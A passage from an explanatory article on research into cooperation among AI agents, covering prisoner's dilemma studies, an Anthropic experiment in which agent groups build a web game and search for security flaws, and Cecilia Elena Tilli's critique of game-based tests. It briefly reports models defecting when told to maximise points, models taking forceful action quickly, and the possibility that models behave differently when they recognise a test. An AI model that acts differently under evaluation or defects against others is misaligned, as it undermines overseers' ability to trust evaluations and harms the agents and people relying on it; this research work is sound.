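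Both experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, without instructions to maximise their points. In CoopEval, newer models given that instruction defected in the plain prisoner's dilemma but mostly cooperated once they could use contracts or a mediator. Models that recognise the incentive to defect may therefore also recognise the value of a rule that removes it.

### Building a game together

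To coordinate on real work, agents also need to keep track of what others are doing. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers counted how many pull requests (proposals to add code to the main version) the agents merged. They also measured code sharing, which is near zero if agents work only on their own files and near one if they mostly make small additions to files written by others.

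The five models coordinated in three different ways:

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files but merged few changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their work, but avoided clashes by hardly touching one another's files.
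- **Sonnet 5** merged most of its work and shared files relatively often.

Agents can therefore achieve a high merge rate by avoiding each other as well as by working together. Avoidance is often sensible, because agents working in separate files can't overwrite each other's work. It fails when a task requires several agents to change the same part of a program, such as when they migrate one backend. Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models but not necessarily the most capable, so its success may be due more to its training than to its general ability.

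All the games were bad, whichever model built them. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling. Giving agents set roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. Changing the instructions did prevent Gemini's deadlocks in the dining philosophers problem. A rule about which fork to take first fully solves that problem, but a list of roles doesn't tell the agents programming a game how their pieces should fit together.

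In a second experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and Opus 4.8 agents found 41. This gap is weak evidence about coordination, because one model may be better at finding flaws. A comparison with agents working alone is more useful. The Mythos Preview group found about ten flaws per million tokens (units of text), while separate Mythos Preview agents found about three per million (21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens). But roughly half of the group's finds were in places the separate agents weren't told to search, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when counting only the places both searched.

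The results of Anthropic's other tests were similarly mixed. Mythos 5 was better than older models at spotting a liar, pooling private facts and making truces, but models of its class could also take forceful action more quickly. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence.

### How far such tests generalise

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that experiments with simple games can't show reliably how advanced agents will behave in real situations. She gives several reasons:

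- **Simplicity.** Results from a prisoner's dilemma may not carry over to richer settings. In complex scenarios, however, researchers can't easily separate cooperation from general reasoning ability.
- **Framing.** A change in the story can alter a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same.
- **Familiarity.** Models have probably read about the classic games during training.
- **Weak pursuit of goals.** A model may cooperate because it isn't competent at pursuing its own interests, which doesn't make it trustworthy.
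- **Awareness of being tested.** Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

These objections weaken the case that ordinary models are more cooperative by nature. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of single-round games, but perhaps only because it hadn't worked out how to profit. Li and Shirado hid from the models that their longer game had several rounds, partly because a model might have read that players do better by cooperating in repeated games. They also began every prompt by telling the model that it was in a study, so it had little reason to mistake the game for a real situation.

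The game-building experiment is less artificial, but its merge rate alone doesn't separate coordination from programming skill. An agent may fail to merge its code because it ignored its colleagues or because it is a poor programmer.

Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep promises even when it leaves them worse off, judge others' trustworthiness well, or dislike seeing others do better. Researchers would first establish how each property affects what happens between agents, then test whether a given model has it. In Piatti and colleagues' fishing and pasture simulations, an example of the first step, agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

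Testing one property at a time makes it practical to use many different tasks, which reduces the influence of any one story. Such tasks may also be easier to disguise as ordinary work. But the approach depends on choosing the right properties, and Tilli acknowledges that an important one may be missing or badly defined. An agent may also behave differently in different groups. The habits of today's models come largely from training them to be helpful and harmless, so those habits may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

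Tilli would therefore keep scenario tests as a check on predictions. For example, researchers could measure how reliably several models keep a promise that puts them at a disadvantage, and use that to predict which will abide by the result of a tournament they lost. They could then put those models on a shared backend and see whether the losers go back to fighting.
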